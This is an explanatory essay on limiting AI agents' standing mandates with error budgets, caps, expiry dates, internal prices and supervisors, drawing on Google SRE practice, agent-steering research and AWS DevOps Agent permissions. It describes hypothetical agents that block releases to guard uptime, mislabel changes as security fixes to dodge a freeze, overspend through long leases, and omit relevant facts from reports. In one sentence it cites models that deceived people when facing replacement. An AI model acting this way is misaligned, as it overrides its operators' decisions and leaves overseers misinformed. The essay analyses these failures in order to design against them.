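Suppose hardware faults take the software firm's product offline for 10 minutes a month, and each release adds 6 minutes on average. A reliability agent whose only job is to prevent outages would prefer no releases at all. A target of 99.9 percent uptime would allow 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, leaving 33.2 minutes after the hardware faults, which is enough for five releases. A target of 99.99 percent would allow only 4.3 minutes, less than the hardware faults alone take up, so the firm could never release anything.

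Google's *Embracing Risk* treats the reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum". Google wants to exceed it only slightly, because making a service much more reliable than necessary means missing chances to add features or cut costs. For an AI agent, the maximum may be more important. If the firm only told the reliability agent to make sure the product reached 99.9 percent, the agent could still make success a little more certain by blocking another release. The product agents therefore need a right to release while the budget lasts. Google even takes down Chubby, an internal service that many of its other systems depend on, if it has had too few real failures in a quarter, so that other teams find out whether their systems can cope without it.

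The reliability unit should not choose its own target. Google calls the choice a product question rather than a technical one, because it depends on how much unreliability users will tolerate and what alternatives they have. Product managers set the target, and a monitoring system that neither side controls measures the result. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (service level objectives, the targets) adds that the target's owner must have the authority to trade reliability against the speed of new features. In the software firm, the owner could be the orchestrator or a person, but not the reliability agent.

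Estimating the monetary value of an improvement can help with the choice. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million and could raise its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The extra 0.09 percent is worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that. A standing mandate leaves out this comparison. However, the calculation counts only the revenue from each failed request, so it understates the loss when a customer leaves for good after an outage.

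Error budgets can also be evaded, and they can postpone some of the outages they are meant to prevent. Under the policy in Thurgood (2018), *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all changes except top-priority repairs and security fixes. A coding agent that wants to release something during such a freeze has a reason to call it a security fix, much as the developers renamed their launches. Google Cloud (2018) warns that developers who keep working during a freeze accumulate unreleased changes, and that a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows when the freeze ends.

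The budget also covers only failures that someone has decided to count. In a worked example from Google, a response counts against availability only if it reports a server error. If the software firm copied this rule, a customer the security agent wrongly turned away could count as successfully served.

The security agent's own budget is harder to set because intrusions vary enormously in the harm they do, whereas one ten-minute outage usually does about as much harm as another. Google gives the example of a contacts application. If it failed to show profile pictures, Google would fix it quickly, but if it showed a user's private contacts to a stranger, Google would consider shutting down the whole service while engineers found the fault. A firm could still set a budget for how often the security agent wrongly blocks people, by limiting the share of legitimate customers it may turn away.

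The evidence for error budgets is Google's account of its own practice, rather than a comparison of companies with and without them. According to Google, the budget works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches. AI organizations may not meet this condition, because an orchestrator can overrule an agent with one message. Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer, which makes an exception harder to get, as the fixed penalty did in Lohmann's model of central banking.

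### Caps, expiry dates, prices and reasons

A bounded mandate is a standing mandate with a spending limit, an expiry date, or a level at which it is satisfied. The error budget sets such a level for reliability, for example 99.9 percent. Purchasing needs other limits, because no similar percentage defines how many processors are enough.

A spending cap prevents unlimited growth, even if every other part of the mandate is wrong. However, it doesn't guide spending below the cap, and an agent with a mandate to secure compute will spend up to the limit. The agent can also comply with a monthly cap while committing the firm to much more. With a cap of $200 a month, for example, it could sign a three-year lease for $7,200. The cap would work better if the full amount of the lease counted against it on the day the agent signed.

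Google's reliability engineers may spend at most half their time on operations work such as answering alerts and handling tickets. When a team exceeds this cap, Google passes the excess work back to the product's developers, which gives them a reason to build software that needs less attention. The software firm could cap the reliability agent's use of spare processors in the same way. If the agent needed more, the product agents would have to supply the rest from their own allocation or write programs that fail less often.

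An expiry date prevents a mandate from outliving its purpose unnoticed. How long it should run depends on what a review costs and what an outdated mandate loses. Suppose a review costs $20, conditions change about once in 20 months, and an outdated mandate loses $50 a month, as the order to hold 100 processors did after demand fell. If the firm reviews the mandate every *T* months, a change goes unnoticed for about *T*/2 months on average. The cost per month is then roughly

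20/*T* + (1/20) × 50 × *T*/2 = 20/*T* + 1.25*T*.

The total cost is lowest when the firm reviews every four months. It is then about $10 a month, half from reviews and half from outdated mandates. Reviewing every month would cost about $21. If an outdated mandate lost four times as much, the best interval would be two months. Google similarly recommends reviewing a new target perhaps every month, then quarterly or less often once the target has proved suitable.

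But an expiry date ends only the mandate, so any leases the agent has signed continue. Expiry also provides no review if the orchestrator renews every mandate automatically. The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a mandate. A purchasing agent can safely stop buying for a few days, but a security agent should keep working and alert a person.

The purchasing agent can learn what a processor is currently worth from an internal price, but not from a cap or an expiry date. In the earlier example, where *c* processors are worth 40√*c* dollars a month, the next one is worth about 20/√*c*. Suppose the product agents, who know how they would use it, offer the purchasing agent that amount. The agent stops buying at 100 processors, where the offers fall to $2, which is what a processor costs. When demand falls, the offers reach $2 at 25 processors, and when it grows, at 225, so the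 agent buys the best number each time without seeing any sales figures.

The price has to come from those who use the processors. If the orchestrator fixed it at $3, the purchasing agent would gain $1 on every processor and would have no reason to stop buying. If the firm rewarded the agent for its profit, the difference between price and cost, and the product agents could buy from nobody else, the purchasing agent would do best by selling only 25 processors at $4 each. It would make $50, but the firm's total gain would fall from $200 to $150. A badly designed price can therefore turn a unit that hoards into one that supplies too little. The firm can avoid this by having the agent pass processors on at cost.

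Google does something like this with Bigtable, a storage system that many of its teams share. Some teams need fast answers, while others only need to work through a lot of data. Google can run separate machines for the teams that don't need fast answers at perhaps 10 to 50 percent of the cost of the faster service, and it shows each team what its choice costs. The teams then have a reason to pick the cheapest service that meets their needs.

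The purchasing agent can also use an internal price to decide when to accept the hospital's offer for some of the firm's electricity, but the price doesn't protect a hospital that can't pay what the electricity is worth to the firm. Prices are also less useful for security, because protection against intruders benefits all the units, and each would prefer the others to pay for it. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards avoid this problem, but the firm has to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

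The easiest of these limits is to write down the reason for a mandate. Google wants every target's documentation to include the rationale behind the numbers, even if they were guesses, so that later engineers don't rely on them too much. A written reason can also help an agent notice changes that it would miss if it had only a precise number. For example, an agent told to "secure compute because customers run the product on our servers" can recognize that it matters when customers start running the software on their own machines.

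The agent still has to learn about the change and consider the reason when it acts. In one run of the news-recommender experiment, the team wrote the limit on misinformation into its documentation and broke it anyway. A stated reason can also give an agent too much freedom. It might drop the backup servers after a quiet year, or stop buying because of a false report that demand has fallen. A sensible compromise would let the purchasing agent pause purchases when the reason no longer seems to apply, but require any unit to ask before dropping a protection.

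### A supervisor that watches the work

Each of these limits depends on someone who foresaw the problem when writing the mandate. A supervisor that follows the work could notice problems that nobody foresaw. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such a supervisor. (They are a different group from the researchers who built the simulated consultancy.)

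Shen, Gong and colleagues describe a team of agents that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner splits the question, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier checks what they found, and a summarizer writes the answer. In one example, the searchers had already delivered the answer, but the verifier kept rejecting it and sending them back to work. Such rejections can turn a success into a failure. Shen, Gong and colleagues think the verifier gave too much weight to its goal of admitting only answers that are beyond doubt. That would make it similar, on a smaller scale, to the reliability agent that blocks every release. But a weak model may also reject a correct answer because it can't tell that it's correct.

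The supervisor sees the original question and reads what one agent is about to pass to the next. It can let the message through, attach a note, or return it to the sender with criticism. Without a supervisor, the team averaged 42.49 out of 100 over seven sets of questions and needed 9.2 turns per question. The score measures how many words the team's answer shares with the correct one.

| How often the supervisor acted | Change in score, untrained | Turns, untrained | Change in score, trained | Turns, trained |
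|---|---|---|---|---|
| At about a quarter of the turns | −1.04 | 13.5 | +3.90 | 10.4 |
| At every handoff | −7.14 | 24.1 | +5.34 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the team worse, and did the most damage when it had to act at every handoff. It may have had the same fault as the verifier, since it also had a narrow job, and an agent whose job is to find problems will tend to find them. Whatever the cause, adding a supervisor does not by itself tie the other agents to their purpose.

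Training changed the result because it rewarded the supervisor for the team's final answers. The training procedure returned to saved points in earlier runs, tried four interventions at each, and let the team continue. It then compared the results with those of runs continued from the same point without an intervention. From this comparison, which resembles a difference reward, the supervisor learned both which moments mattered and which interventions helped.

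With the trained supervisor acting at every handoff, the score on one set of questions that require several pieces of evidence rose from 38.8 to 56.9, but scores on two of the three sets of simpler questions fell, from 48.7 to 45.2 and from 46.0 to 43.2. Close supervision seems to have helped when the work had many steps that could go wrong and interfered when it had few.

In a separate test with a single search agent, the researchers compared supervision during the work with a check at the end. Without training, the supervisor raised the score by 1.84 points, while the final check lowered it by about 1. With training, the supervisor raised it by 6.66 points and the final check by about 2. This fits the case of the software teams whose reviewers approved each other's mistakes, since a reviewer who sees only the finished work learns of a problem late, if at all.

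The experiment used small models, with 7 billion parameters for the team and 8 billion for the supervisor. Much more capable models might need less help or supervise better without training. The tasks were also all searches with a known correct answer. The orchestrator of a software firm would rarely have such an answer, because nobody knows the right number of processors for next March. A supervisor trained on such scores would also have no reason to raise anything the scores left out, such as harm to outsiders.

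### What the supervisor does not know

Even a well-trained supervisor can judge only what it sees. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists have already studied this difficulty. They treat the orchestrator as the principal, which assigns the work, and the units as its agents, which have information the principal lacks and may have different goals. They call the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does "agency loss".

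Economists distinguish two forms of the problem. Hidden information is something the agent knows before it gets the job and the principal doesn't, such as a used-car seller's knowledge that the car is bad. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards unseen, as when an employee works less hard than he claims. An orchestrator could face hidden information when it chooses a model for the purchasing post, because it can't tell from a few trial orders whether the model will hoard. The orchestrator could face hidden action once the agent is negotiating with suppliers.

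Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why the supervisor of a group of language models can't fully inspect the units it oversees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so if ten units each read as much as they can hold, a supervisor running the same model can hold only a tenth of what they read. It also can't read a unit's goals from the billions of numbers that make up the model, and it usually sees a unit's explanation of a decision rather than the reasoning that led to it. Better technology might make more of this visible, but Rauba and colleagues reply that the supervisor would then be redoing all the work, leaving little reason to delegate it.

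Two kinds of remedy from economics have been proposed. The principal can restrict which outcomes the agents are able to bring about, or change what they gain from each one. The example used to illustrate the second is a mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. A good result is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort, so the owner can expect $1,000. In this example, a $100 bonus for a good result is enough to make the miner work hard, which raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

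A purchasing agent that works from written instructions has no wage, so a bonus can affect its behavior only if the developer uses it as a reward in training. Restricting outcomes is the more practical remedy for such agents. The firm could immediately remove the tool for signing three-year leases, without knowing anything about the agent's motives.

The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and it may be wrong about the source of the problem. Its evidence that goals conflict comes mainly from tests in which models deceived people, in some cases after learning that someone planned to replace the models. Rauba and colleagues add that differences in information do no harm when agents report truthfully and their incentives agree with the principal's. But a purchasing agent can report truthfully and still leave the orchestrator badly informed, because it reports only what is relevant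 to its mandate. It might read in a supplier's letter that a competitor has lost half its customers, and leave this out of a report on prices. It could do this without a secret plan, because its mandate already gives it a different goal from the firm's.

Besides asking the units to be honest, the orchestrator therefore needs some information that doesn't pass through them. To track reliability, Google has its monitoring system measure uptime. The orchestrator could likewise get the number of busy processors directly from the servers, and occasionally read a sample of a unit's original correspondence instead of its summary. These checks won't reveal everything a specialist knows, but the number of idle processors is often enough for the orchestrator to question the next order.

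### What a current operations agent may do unasked

Developers already sell agents that do work like that of the software firm's reliability unit. One is DevOps Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts an investigation automatically when a monitoring tool or ticketing system reports an incident. It examines measurements, logs, code changes and release history to look for the cause, then proposes a plan to fix it. It can also review new code before release, and generate and run tests in environments the customer provides.

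AWS earlier advised customers to give the agent read-only access to their systems, without permission to modify or delete anything. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, an article on the company's community site, describes one type of system where the agent has view-only access, which the customer can check and revoke. An agent limited in this way can only make suggestions, however strongly it pursues perfect uptime.

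In June 2026 AWS added a way for the agent to make changes itself. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a set of permissions for actions that an operator has approved. It covers almost everything a customer can do on AWS, including renting servers and deleting databases, and contains no spending limit. It leaves out nearly all control over accounts, identities and access rights, allowing the agent only to look up a few facts about them, so the agent can't use these permissions to give itself more. This is a real example of what the economic models of central banking took for granted, that the holder of a mandate can't enlarge its own powers.

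Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a report on an IT company's blog, describes these permissions as rather broad but quotes AWS's explanation that they are a ceiling and "not a standing grant". AWS tells customers to narrow them to the actions they want to allow. An operator also has to approve each change just before the agent makes it, and the agent then receives access for that operation only. As AWS's *API ApprovalAction* shows, the agent's work pauses and the operator's decision carries the identifier of the waiting step, so approval of one step doesn't extend to the next.

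These controls tightly restrict single actions, but they don't specify how much reliability the customer wants. Investigating an incident has a natural end, because the agent either finds the cause or doesn't. So does checking that an infrastructure change grants no more permissions than the application needs. But AWS also lists "proactive incident prevention", in which the agent studies past incidents and recommends improvements to keep the same problems from recurring. There will always be another incident to learn from, and each recommendation will look reasonable to an operator who considers it in isolation.

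The agent can also write instructions for another agent, such as code improvements for AWS's coding agent Kiro to implement. Those instructions then have to include any limit that matters, or the coding agent may never receive it.

An error budget gives an operator grounds to reject a reliability agent's plan even when the agent's diagnosis is correct and the plan is sound. Suppose a failed server takes the firm's product offline for 5 minutes, and the agent recommends renting a second set of servers to prevent a repeat. If 38 of the month's 43 minutes of allowed downtime remain and the servers would cost more than the outage did, the operator can turn the plan down and let the product agents release their next version.
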